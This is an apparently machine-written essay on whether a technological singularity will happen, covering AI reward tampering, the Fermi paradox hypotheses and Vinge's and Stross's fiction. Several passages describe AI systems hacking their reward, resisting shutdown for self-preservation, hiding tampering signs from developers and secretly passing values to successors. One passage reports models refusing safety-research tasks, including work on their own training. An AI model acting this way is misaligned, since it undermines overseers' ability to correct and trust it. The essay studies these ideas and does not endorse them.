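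In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied idealised agents that could alter their own inputs with a device called a delusion box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarises their reasoning. An agent that seeks reward uses the box because it then receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while its average without the box is below 1. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a goal or to make correct predictions would also use the box, but that an agent that seeks knowledge would not do so consistently. *Model-based Utility Functions* cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs.

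The AI researcher Joscha Bach expressed the general idea as the claim that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, though it is a slogan without a proof. If it were true, an AI might improve itself just enough to hack its reward function and then stop.

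Whether an AI has this temptation depends on its goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out principled ways for designers to avoid the problem. Salib adds that developers will tend to discard systems that show signs of tampering early in training, though a system that hides the signs might survive.

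Even an AI that did seize its own reward might not stay idle, because it would want the reward to continue. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable circumstances, their reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. If such an AI gets a reward of 1 a year and people have a 10 per cent chance of switching it off each year, it can expect about ten years of reward. Better defences that cut the risk to 1 per cent would raise that to about a hundred years. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-preservation, control over the environment (including the people in it) and self-improvement among the aims useful for almost any goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources elsewhere to protect it.

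Salib's argument does have some force for this kind of AI. A successor that wanted reward for itself would have no reason to protect its maker's reward, so the AI might build walls and spare power supplies rather than a cleverer version of itself. It would then not set off an intelligence explosion, but it would still be dangerous to anyone who tried to unplug it.

### What current models do

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a model declining to help build a successor because the successor's goals might drift. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

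In November 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on whether three Claude models would undermine research meant to adjust the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models. The institute was concerned that a model might have learned to preserve its own capabilities or those of its successors. It found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often openly refused tasks, including some that would have contributed directly to their own training or deployment.

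That looks a little like the reluctance Salib predicts, but the models also refused research that would reduce a model's autonomy, and objecting to tighter limits on AI is different from fearing a more capable successor. Refusals also became rarer in newer models. In 2026, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four later Claude models for the institute in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They again found no unprompted sabotage, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 Preview hardly ever refused. If reluctance came from understanding the danger, more capable models should show more of it.

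The low refusal rate is only weak evidence against Salib's argument. The tasks involved safety research rather than building more capable models, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers also train models to be helpful, so a low refusal rate is a poor guide to what a system with firm goals of its own would do.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question closer to the choice Salib describes. A model must imagine designing its successor and choose either to follow the official specification, even if its own preferences are lost, or to secretly pass on its own values. It can't choose not to build the successor. A direct test of Salib's argument would add that option and vary the stated chance of goal drift, to see whether models become less willing to build the successor as that chance rises.

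## Why an advanced civilisation might not expand: the transcension and aestivation hypotheses

Salib's argument is about an AI that has yet to improve itself. Suppose instead that intelligence explosions do happen, and some have already happened on other planets. The resulting minds should by now have reached us or built something we could see through a telescope, but we have found no sign of them. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. The Cato Unbound essay *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* described five decades of searching for alien intelligence as fruitless.

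Before co-writing *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) with Ćirković, Sandberg and Armstrong calculated that a civilisation could use the resources of one solar system to send colonising devices to almost every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. A civilisation with a billion years' head start would have had plenty of time to take over our whole supercluster of galaxies. Expansion should also be easier for machines than for living things. In a 2024 paper discussed on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Michael Garrett considers machines especially well adapted to long journeys through a harsh environment.

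Superintelligent civilisations may exist but have no wish to expand through space, which would explain why we see no sign of them. They might lose interest in outer space, as the transcension hypothesis proposes, or they might be saving their resources for later, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes.

### Turning inward

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space" (ever smaller, denser, faster and more efficient computation) and eventually into something like a black hole. He had presented the idea at a Royal Society conference in 2010.

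An advanced civilisation might stay small because signals can't travel faster than light. A signal crosses 30 centimetres in a nanosecond but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. A mind that thought a million times faster than we do would experience the wait for a reply from there as more than eight million years. The minds in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* stay home for a similar reason, because they would lose bandwidth if they left. The philosopher Clément Vidal, whose work Centauri Dreams also describes, adds that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones.

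Smart also lists the advantages that some people see in black holes. They might be ideal for computing, learning and harvesting energy, and for travelling forward in time, since time passes more slowly near them. Civilisations might also merge inside black holes, which might produce new universes.

Smart argues mainly by analogy with biology that *every* civilisation goes this way. Identical twins differ in countless small ways but go through the same stages of growth. He thinks the universe also develops, with most events unpredictable but a few, including the move to inner space, bound to happen. On this view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a "developmental failure", and such failures are very rare late in an organism's development. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) he still suggested that advanced intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated" to turn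 inward.

The arguments about speed show only that a fast mind should keep its thinking in one place. It could still send out slow probes to fetch more matter or to stop rivals from taking it first. The biological analogy has a deeper problem. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has had a very long time to remove the ones that didn't. The universe would need a similar history of many earlier universes reproducing and competing, but nobody has seen a universe reproduce.

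Smart proposes tests of the transcension hypothesis. Every civilisation's stray radio, television and radar signals should stop when it enters its own singularity, and the visible evidence of its planet and atmosphere should later disappear too. He also predicts a "transcension zone", an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable region where planets with signs of life should be much rarer than further out, because the older civilisations there have already left.

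Astronomers haven't detected any alien broadcasts, so they can't watch one stop. Even if they saw one stop, the civilisation might have died out or switched to cables rather than transcended. A shortage of living planets in the inner ring would be better evidence of transcension, unless the region is simply a worse place for life.

The predictions about planets also imply that a civilisation could leave the rest of the galaxy alone and still use up its own world, so transcension would not necessarily spare the Earth.

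Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, suggests a milder variant, in which a sufficiently advanced intellect does not need a technological civilisation. Civilisations in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels can likewise "Sublime", which means leaving the material universe.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations are asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer. It starts from Landauer's limit, a result in physics about the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

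$$E > kT\ln 2$$

*E* is the energy, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and *k* is a constant of nature. At half the temperature, erasing a bit takes half as much energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running backwards to where it started, but it still has to correct errors and clear new memory.

The radiation that fills the universe is now at about 3 kelvin (three degrees above absolute zero), and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than the faint radiation produced by the accelerating expansion itself, which has a temperature of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. On these figures, converting the mass of the Earth into energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe now. A civilisation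 that ran as software could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant.

The full gain is probably out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, and they treat a system at that temperature as more realistic. The universe will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's formula, erasing a bit would then take roughly 300 million times less energy than it does now, which is still a good reason to wait if the rest of the argument holds.

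Aestivating civilisations would still expand at first, to secure raw materials, before going quiet. Latecomers could take those materials while a civilisation slept, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard, both to keep out invaders and to stop its own members from waking early. The guards might also forbid young civilisations to launch self-replicating probes. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Sandberg, points out that we wouldn't notice such guards until we broke their rules, and that they might then destroy us. If so, a singularity on Earth could go ahead only until it began to threaten resources that another civilisation was saving.

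A sleeping civilisation would also want to prevent waste. It could let the stars burn, since an average star turns less than a tenth of one per cent of its mass into energy over its lifetime. But collisions between galaxies throw matter out of reach, and very large stars collapse into black holes. Sandberg and colleagues say astronomers should look for signs that something is preventing such losses. Moving a galaxy out of a collision's path over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion suns, and nobody has seen anything like it. They conclude that any sleepers near us must have fairly local interests or not mind losing touch with distant matter. One of the three was more doubtful in a post called *Hidden universal expansion*, where he thought even a sleeping civilisation should have automatic processes collecting gas between the galaxies and keeping stars from drifting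 away.

### The dispute over the thermodynamics

The physicist Charles Bennett, a pioneer in the physics of computation, thinks the reason for waiting is based on a mistake. He, Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argue this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019).

Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. The aestivation argument assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, where the energy cost depends on the temperature. But the universe is full of other places to put it. Take two objects, one hot and one cold. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can clear the memory by pushing its disorder into the colder object, and can continue until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

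$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{\ln 2}$$

where *S* is the entropy of the two objects at the start and *S*ₘₐₓ is the most they could have with the same total energy. The difference is their negentropy, and the temperature of the background doesn't appear in the formula. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, today or in a trillion years.

Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that a computer could erase information by using up an ordered store of something other than energy, but they assumed that making such a store would take work unless one existed naturally. Bennett and colleagues answer that such stores exist everywhere in nature, since anything out of equilibrium with its surroundings can serve as one. A star shining into empty space wastes negentropy, so a civilisation that cares about computation should want to capture that negentropy soon.

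Part of the original argument survives. Waiting yields as large a gain as Sandberg and colleagues said if a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it until everything is at one temperature. The only resource left is then the difference between that temperature and the colder background. The civilisation gets almost nothing after the first round if it exploits this difference as it grows, but if it waits until the background has stopped cooling, the number of erasures it can perform rises in inverse proportion to the final temperature.

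Even at this stage the civilisation could put off the wait by building an insulated container around some of the background radiation. It could store disorder in this cold space and remove it later. Each container needs matter for its walls, so the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless.

This suggests that aliens would have reason to gather resources now instead of staying quiet. Sandberg confirmed that the comment had summarised his reasoning fairly, but he didn't endorse the model that Bennett and his co-authors built from it. Bennett and his co-authors warn that the model leaves out much of cosmology, and that both arguments may fail if a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of background radiation. But their central point, that there are many places to put entropy today, depends on ordinary thermodynamics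 and is hard to dispute.

### Why one exception is enough

If the physics of aestivation had worked out, or if Smart is right about the attractions of inner space, most advanced civilisations would stay quiet. But the silence we observe requires all of them to. The anonymous forum question *What could restrain post-singularity societies from spreading across the Galaxy?* points out that if nine civilisations out of ten stay home and the tenth spreads, the galaxy is still transformed. A small splinter group might be enough, unless somebody stopped it.

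If a galaxy has produced 5,000 advanced civilisations and each has a one in 1,000 chance of expanding, the chance that none of them does is about 0.7 per cent. For at least an even chance that none expands, each one's chance of expanding would have to be below about one in 7,000. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a 1966 remark that Centauri Dreams quotes, suggested that for any project physics allows, however big or crazy, one technological society in a million may feel driven to do it. At that rate the galaxy would probably stay quiet, but a million such galaxies would produce about 5,000 civilisations that expand, and some of those could cross from one galaxy to another.

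Smart's transcension hypothesis is vulnerable to this objection because he allows for a few developmental failures, and a civilisation that fails in his sense stays in ordinary space and could spread through it.

Sandberg and colleagues raise the objection themselves, saying that one unusual civilisation, or a group within one, is enough to break an explanation of this kind. They answer that a very old civilisation could enforce a single choice throughout its territory. If we live inside that territory, the result would look to us like universal agreement, even though civilisations that have never met don't have to make the same choice. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper had complained that many solutions to the Fermi paradox leave such coordination unexplained, and enforcement explains it.

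But the enforcer has to be everywhere that a rival might start, so it must already have expanded. This answer therefore explains the silence only by abandoning the claim that advanced civilisations don't expand. A message also takes 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster, so the guards would have to act on their own authority, and keep the same goals, for hundreds of billions of years. Salib doubts that an AI could be sure that even one successor would keep its goals.

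### Few civilisations, or none

A simpler explanation is that advanced civilisations are very rare. Nobody knows how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, or how often it leads to a technological civilisation. If either step is improbable enough, there is no other civilisation to choose whether to expand, and we need no theory of what superhuman minds want. An explanation based on motives has to hold for every civilisation and every faction within it, while a single improbable step would reduce the number of civilisations everywhere.

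Garrett's explanation of the rarity is less convincing. He proposes that AI destroys most technological civilisations within 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. Centauri Dreams points out that the machines might outlive their makers and go exploring. We see no civilisations spanning stars or galaxies, which Garrett takes to mean that these too are "exceedingly rare or non-existent". AI could explain that as well only if it destroyed itself along with its makers, or never became able to carry on without them.

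Hanson has a model in which some civilisations do expand and we still see nothing. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, each expanding civilisation occupies a growing bubble of space, and we can exist only in a place that no bubble has reached. If the bubbles grow almost as fast as light, we would first see one only shortly before it reached us. Hanson says the model also allows for a very large number of quiet civilisations for each expanding one. The expanding ones still have to be rare enough to have left room for us. Garrett (2025) has since suggested that advanced civilisations may leave traces too subtle or strange for our present methods to find.

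We can infer from the silence that few civilisations have expanded visibly, at least within the region whose light has had time to reach us, but not whether this is because civilisations are rare or because they rarely expand in ways we could see. If there are hardly any civilisations, even a very strong tendency to expand would have left no trace, so an empty sky is poor evidence that a superhuman mind built on Earth would stay here.

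## Vernor Vinge's worlds without a singularity

In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vernor Vinge wondered whether we hear nothing from other species because they have already gone through a singularity, as Victoria Varga (1987) reported in her review, *Put government in a museum*. Vinge came to such questions partly because he wanted to write about people travelling between the stars thousands of years from now, but expected the future to become unknowable within decades.

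In *Vernor Vinge* (2003), an interview by Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge mentioned two ways round the problem. A writer can invent a disaster big enough to send civilisation back to technology that readers can follow, or a law of nature that limits progress. He said that readers of hard science fiction can often spot where an author has done this. In a talk to software developers, Vinge (2005) estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures, including almost all of his own, have superhuman beings somewhere in the background.

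### A regime that bans technology, and an empty Earth

In *The Peace War* (1984), scientists at an American weapons laboratory invent a device that encloses anything in a mirrored sphere, called a bobble, that not even a nuclear explosion can penetrate. A group calling itself the Peace Authority uses the device to seal off anything that might help make a weapon, and takes control of most of the world. According to Kirkus Reviews, it also forbids high-energy devices and biological research. A few people, the Tinkers, keep advancing technology in secret, and their underground eventually overthrows the Authority.

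Vinge gave this regime a weapon that nobody could resist, and the regime still lost to people working in hiding. This fits his non-fiction, in which he expected bans on thinking machines to fail. The plot isn't evidence, but it suggests he thought a ban would need a near-monopoly on violence across most of the planet. Even that only delays progress, which resumes when the Authority falls. In the sequel, humanity reaches its singularity in the twenty-third century.

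The sequel, *Marooned in Realtime*, relies on time stopping inside bobbles, which lets anyone who enters one make a one-way trip to the future. Varga describes the last government on Earth, in New Mexico, which has shrunk to a kind of amusement park where tourists come to pay taxes and vote. Its president, tired of feeling unnecessary, bobbles himself and some followers 500 years ahead, where they find that everyone outside the bobbles has vanished. The few hundred people who were inside bobbles at the time gather fifty million years later to start a colony, and one of them murders its leader, Marta Korolev, by leaving her outside when the rest jump forward. She lives out her life alone on the planet and keeps a diary that Jo Walton (2009), in *Murder in deep time*, considers the best thing in the book.

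The novel shows the singularity only through what people took with them into stasis. A reader who commented on Walton's essay remembered two couples, though he said he might have the details wrong. One couple spent their life savings on the best equipment they could buy before entering stasis. The other couple entered a few months later, packed as if for a weekend's camping, and the supplies they had bought at a local shop were far better. In our own history, a cheap phone has overtaken the supercomputers of the 1980s, but that took decades.

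With this device, the singularity still happens, but Vinge tells the story through people who missed it so that he never has to describe it. The device therefore gives no reason why a singularity wouldn't happen. Vinge also has to assume that whatever humanity became had no further use for the Earth, because a superhuman civilisation that wanted the planet's matter would have left the survivors no planet to return to.

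### The Zones of Thought

For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge built the limit into physics. The galaxy in this novel has four regions, one around another, and the laws of nature allow more intelligence and more speed the further out one goes. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* and Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*, describe them:

| Zone | Position | What nature allows there |
|---|---|---|
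| Unthinking Depths | The core of the galaxy | No thought at even the human level |
| Slow Zone | Around the core; includes Earth | Human minds and limited AI, but nothing faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Faster-than-light travel, antigravity, and AI at or above the human level |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Minds like gods |

The Beyond lets Vinge write about interstellar civilisations. Its inhabitants have most of the technology that science fiction readers enjoy, yet they are still people whose motives a reader can understand. Superhuman minds exist too, but mostly outside the Beyond. In a 2011 Gizmodo interview, *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, he said that the series makes the singularity spatial instead of temporal, with each zone a different stage. A civilisation in the Beyond that wants to become superhuman can therefore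 move to another zone instead of waiting for a later stage of history.

The border doesn't keep out every superhuman mind. The villain of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is the Blight, a superhuman AI that human researchers wake after five billion years, and it absorbs millions of civilisations. Vinge called it a "bottom feeder" because it is one of the few minds of its kind that try to make a living along the edge of the Transcend. The characters ask a stronger mind for help and it declines. Vinge paraphrased its position as that of a homeowner who can see the man next door poisoning the plants but doesn't want a shooting match with him. Superhuman minds therefore stay out of the plot partly because of physics and partly because they aren't interested.

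In a 1999 interview with Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Vinge said that nobody can make a superhuman creature in the Slow Zone, and that one arriving from outside would "either die or have to suspend operations or become dumber". This is a much stronger limit than any that sceptics propose for the real world. A shortage of chips or good ideas limits how fast people can develop a better mind, but if somebody gave them the finished program and a big enough computer, it would run, whereas in the Slow Zone it wouldn't. Some simpler goods do still work lower down, even though only nearly sentient factories at the top can make them, according to a passage quoted in *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*.

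### Why the dreams failed

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, about 8,000 years from now, and none of its characters knows that the zones exist. Two human fleets, the Qeng Ho, who are traders, and the Emergents, who are slavers, meet at a strange star with one planet, inhabited by spider-like aliens. After a battle, the survivors of both fleets must wait together until the aliens develop industry that can help repair their ships. Humans live for about five hundred years, according to *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011), and have settled much of the galaxy at slower-than-light speeds. But their computers still run on a core of Unix, an operating system from around 1970, and a "programmer-archaeologist" who can find the right piece of ancient code is in great demand.

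The humans in Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* have no true AI, nanotechnology or faster-than-light travel, which they call the Failed Dreams. Reactor, a science fiction site, describes these as goals that kept receding as people chased them. Jo Walton also lists automatic translation and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer.

The reason is that they live in the Slow Zone, and they have no way to find this out. Everyone they have heard from lives there too, and all the failed research was done there. There are clues, such as the star and an antigravity material that the aliens dig up, but nobody has the theory to make sense of them. The planet lies close to the border with the Beyond, where the aliens' great inventor could have had everything he imagined. At the end Pham Nuwen, the trader who most resents the limits, decides to look for something better and sets off towards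 the core. Readers of the earlier novel know that this is the wrong direction. Vinge described the explanation to *Prometheus* as a spoiler, because anyone who reads *Deepness* first is as ignorant of it as the characters are.

Vinge never offered the Zones as a theory about the real galaxy. He told Gizmodo that they rest on a "magical" assumption and that "in reality we're all in the Slow Zone". He probably meant that the speed of light is a limit everywhere, with no Beyond to escape to. He can't have meant that superhuman minds are impossible here, as they are in the Slow Zone, because that same year he told John Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that barring catastrophes such as nuclear war he would be surprised if the singularity hadn't happened by 2030.

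The characters' ignorance is more relevant to our world than the Zones are. If AI research stalled for a century, the cause might be a law of nature, a single missing idea, or a task too complicated for human programmers, and any of these could leave the same record of failed projects. The Qeng Ho have thousands of years of such records. If they concluded that AI is impossible, they would be wrong about the galaxy as a whole, even though it is impossible everywhere they have visited. A long stall in our research would be similarly poor evidence that a singularity can never happen, though it would be good evidence that one isn't close.

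The Emergents have also found a substitute for AI. They put their victims into a state called Focus, in which a person works obsessively on one speciality, such as translating the aliens' language. Walton calls it mind-slavery, and notes that the aliens mistake the Focused for AIs in revolt. It is an unpleasant but reasonable guess that people who can't build thinking machines may still want what such machines would have done for them.

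### A society that can't get any better

In the 1999 interview, Vinge said the pessimism of *Deepness* was partly realistic and partly a way to make the story easier to tell. For him, the great unknown was whether hardware would keep improving and lead to superhuman intelligence. He was "relatively pessimistic" about a future in which it didn't, because he doubted that a utopia with no room to improve and nowhere to move could last.

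One example in the novel is Namqem, a rich planetary civilisation with hundreds of millions of people who understand how free trade works and thousands of years of history to learn from. Vinge ruled out invasion and natural catastrophe because he wanted to know how such people could still fail. They fail because they keep optimising, and each improvement in efficiency removes some slack, as when a factory keeps no spare parts because deliveries always arrive on time. Eventually a small breakdown can spread through everything. Meanwhile, interest groups collect special rules for themselves, an idea Vinge took from an economist whose name he couldn't remember, probably Mancur Olson. Pham's fleet arrives and perhaps saves a few billion lives, but Vinge pointed out that restoring Namqem perfectly would only have put it back on course for the same disaster.

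Vinge told *Prometheus* that he didn't know whether any of this was true and prayed that it wasn't. But unlike the Zones, the argument is about the real world, and one could test parts of it against economic history. It concerns what would follow if technology levelled off, and gives no reason to think that it will.

### The talk of 2007

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. Nobody can plan for what follows a singularity, so he asked what to plan for if it never came. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), it never comes because people never work out how to write software that makes full use of the hardware, which keeps improving for a while.

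In Vinge's scenario, ambitious software projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary of the talk, lists earlier failures at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. After such failures, buyers see little point in more advanced chips and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. Research on new materials stagnates because it needs better computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest, which leaves people with superb home entertainment and enormous databases that nobody can properly exploit. Neither strong AI nor anything that depends on it arrives. People come to call the period the Age of Failed Dreams.

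In two talks in 2005 he had reduced the idea to a formula, which he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law. The most that a software system can achieve, *E*, rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware, *H*:

$$E = c \log H$$

where *c* is a constant. Hardware a thousand times as powerful as some starting point gives an effectiveness of 3 units, hardware a million times as powerful gives 6, and an effectiveness of 12 takes hardware a trillion times as powerful. If hardware doubles every two years, the step from 3 to 6 takes about twenty years and the step from 6 to 12 about forty.

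This is the only device in Vinge's work that he argued for as a possible future of our own world, and he gave a mechanism for each step. The step about demand is the weakest, because people buy chips for many purposes and may need more of them to get the same result if the software is inefficient. He also had to assume that nobody ever finds the missing method.

He drew three futures from it, all of which also assume that nobody invents faster-than-light travel. He plotted them on a graph of the power people control against population.

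In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. The policy fails one "bad afternoon", and in the Foundation's account the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was sceptical about the best-known predictions of nuclear winter, but he thought military planners keep raising the amount of damage they consider acceptable.

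In "The Golden Age", Vinge's hopeful scenario, population falls peacefully to around three billion, living standards become high everywhere, and education and the internet make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Vinge recommended research on longer lives for this scenario, because people who expect to be alive in five hundred years have a reason to look after the future.

"The Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which Vinge feared was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He illustrated it with *Deepness*, where archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" recover lost tools. Nobody knows how far civilisation would fall in such disasters or how long a recovery would take, because we have only one civilisation to observe. This lack of other examples was part of his case for self-sufficient settlements in space. Over thousands of years they would have separate histories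 and could compare them by radio, as distant human worlds sometimes do in *Deepness*.

Vinge's futures delay a singularity more than they rule it out. In a cycle of collapses, each recovery gives people another chance at one. Even in the Golden Age scenario, Vinge thought it reasonable to expect that the species would become "something greater" within the next 20,000 to 50,000 years.

### What he still believed

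None of this changed Vinge's forecast. In the notes for his 2007 talk, he warned anyone who found them out of context that he still regarded the singularity as the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. Vinge (2010) said the same to a conference of AI researchers and kept his predicted range of 2005 to 2030, which had not ended when he died in March 2024.

The word "non-catastrophic" weakens the forecast, because a singularity could be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and still probably not happen. This would be true if, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent, of a singularity 30 per cent and of everything else 20 per cent. Vinge gave no such numbers, but in a September 2005 talk he had called the singularity "not at all a sure thing". The Foundation's summary omits "non-catastrophic" and describes the singularity as his most likely outcome overall.

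### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge gave his list of symptoms so that people could watch for them. The first was that writing software would remain a software engineering task. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic. Engineers haven't disappeared, since people there still decide what to build and supervise the work, but the world would look very different if software had proved too hard for everyone.

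The symptom also fails in light of Vinge's April 2005 talk, where he listed its opposite, the "end of software engineering", as something to expect just before a singularity. He divided programs into those that people can prove correct, those that engineers can build step by step from a clear specification, and "Mongo projects", huge projects that customers badly want but can't specify, although they are sure they will recognise success when they see it. He guessed that programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching. The resulting software would waste more computing power than even the worst programmers of 2005 did, and the source of the waste would be hard to find. He wondered whether anyone should trust such software with people's lives.

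This is a fairly good description of a large language model. Developers train it instead of writing out its behaviour, no specification covers everything that users ask of it, and nobody can fully interpret the result. In this respect, the software of 2026 looks more like Vinge's run-up to a singularity than his Age of Failed Dreams.

The databases have also proved useful, since developers train these models on much of the internet's text. Automatic translation, which the people of *Deepness* can't have, is now routine, as *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* points out. Governments can still lose fortunes on software that never works, but such failures haven't reduced the demand for hardware. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, the computing power that a dollar buys still doubles roughly every 20 months, so Moore's law still holds in this loose sense.

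Murphy's counterpoint has held up better than the list. On the capability index that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of training compute adds roughly the same number of points, which is the kind of logarithmic relation Vinge described. Progress has continued anyway because effective compute doubles more than three times a year. The index could be scaled differently, so this doesn't prove Vinge's formula. Even if the formula is right, it doesn't specify how many points a system needs to do useful research, and his scenario depends on that number being out of reach.

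The formula becomes more worrying for optimists if hardware growth slows. In 2007 Vinge imagined plenty of computing power and no software able to use it, whereas researchers in 2026 more often complain that they have too few chips to test their ideas. If AI stalls now, the likelier causes are a shortage of chips, energy or data, or the rising difficulty of each further improvement. Some of his predictions could still come true if that happens. Nobody has built the general assembler, a nanotechnological machine that could make almost anything. His notes also describe ageing nerds in retirement homes asking where the singularity is, but that scene is set in 2040, which is still to come.

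## Charles Stross: an essay against the singularity and novels about it

Vinge expected a singularity but kept inventing ways to write stories without one. The British novelist Charles Stross wrote two novels in which a singularity happens, *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Accelerando* (2005), and then argued on his blog that one probably won't happen.

Charles Stross writes in *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011) that readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him as if he were a true believer in the singularity. His short answer was that Santa Claus doesn't exist. In his longer, more cautious answer, he admits he can't prove that a human-level AI won't rapidly make itself godlike, but he thinks it's unlikely.

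### Machines nobody would want

Stross assumes that people could reach superhuman AI only by first building human-level AI, and he doubts that anyone has much reason to build that. Human intelligence evolved because it helped primates survive, and it came with laziness, unstable moods, a need for sleep and wishes of its own. A company that has paid to develop a machine wants none of these. People want computers that understand ordinary language and can take a hint, not a self-driving car that argues about where to go or a robot housekeeper that spends the day watching sport.

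A conscious machine would also raise moral problems. Switching it off might be murder, and governments might restrict research on such machines as they do research on human embryos. Stross therefore expects machines that look after people more and more attentively, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

Stross takes an idea for such a machine from the novelist Karl Schroeder, and had already used it in his novel *Rule 34*. In this account, consciousness is a way of modelling what goes on inside a body, normally one's own. But some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object, so a mind's sense of self can be separated from its body. Designers might then build an AI whose sense of self is centred on its user. It would experience the user's needs as its own and have no separate self with competing needs. Stross thinks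 it would be no more likely to attack its user than we are to shoot ourselves, and he sees almost no chance that it would raise its own intelligence.

An AI designed to treat one user's needs as its own would have no such attachment to anyone else, so it might help that user harm other people. The design also doesn't clearly remove the drive to self-improve. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that an AI needn't care about itself to value becoming smarter. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would seek a better algorithm only in order to win, and an AI devoted to its user could seek one for the user's sake.

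### Uploading and simulation

Uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, is another route to superhuman minds, because the copy could run faster on faster chips. Stross thinks uploading may be possible, but expects it to cause a religious conflict fiercer than the one over abortion. If the copy is the person, a mind is just a pattern of connections in the brain, and the dead no longer exist. Believers who reject that conclusion might decide that uploading kills people and leaves a soulless imitation, or that it traps the soul in a computer, away from God.

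Several commenters thought religions would adapt, as they have adapted to modern medicine. Religious resistance would also have to succeed in every country that could develop the technology, including largely secular ones.

Stross also doubts that uploaded people would flourish, because our minds evolved to run a body in a natural environment. He quotes Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind among AI programs to someone in a diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. One commenter replied that uploads would have the human motives that Stross's obedient machines lack, and might run much faster than we do. Stross answered that chips were already close to their limits, with signal paths only a handful of atoms wide, and that stacking circuits in layers would create heat without making them cheaper. The computing power a dollar buys has kept growing since then, which weakens his answer.

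The remaining argument is about Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation. If later civilisations run enough detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with lives like ours will be simulated. Stross can't disprove this, but he thinks the inhabitants of a simulation could never test it, and he doubts that anyone able to build one would be interested in ancestors as primitive as us. He concludes that none of the three ideas offers much guidance on how to live, and that it would be unwise to plan on any of them coming true in his lifetime. This advice is sensible but isn't evidence about whether a singularity will happen.

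Robin Hanson, whose own sceptical post Stross had linked to, replied in *Stross on Singularity*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful believers in the singularity would agree that designers would leave out human failings and that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out to other minds. Neither point helps predict when AI will appear, how fast it will improve or how fast the economy will grow as a result. He also pointed out that even a tiny fraction of a vast number of descendants could simulate more people than have ever lived.

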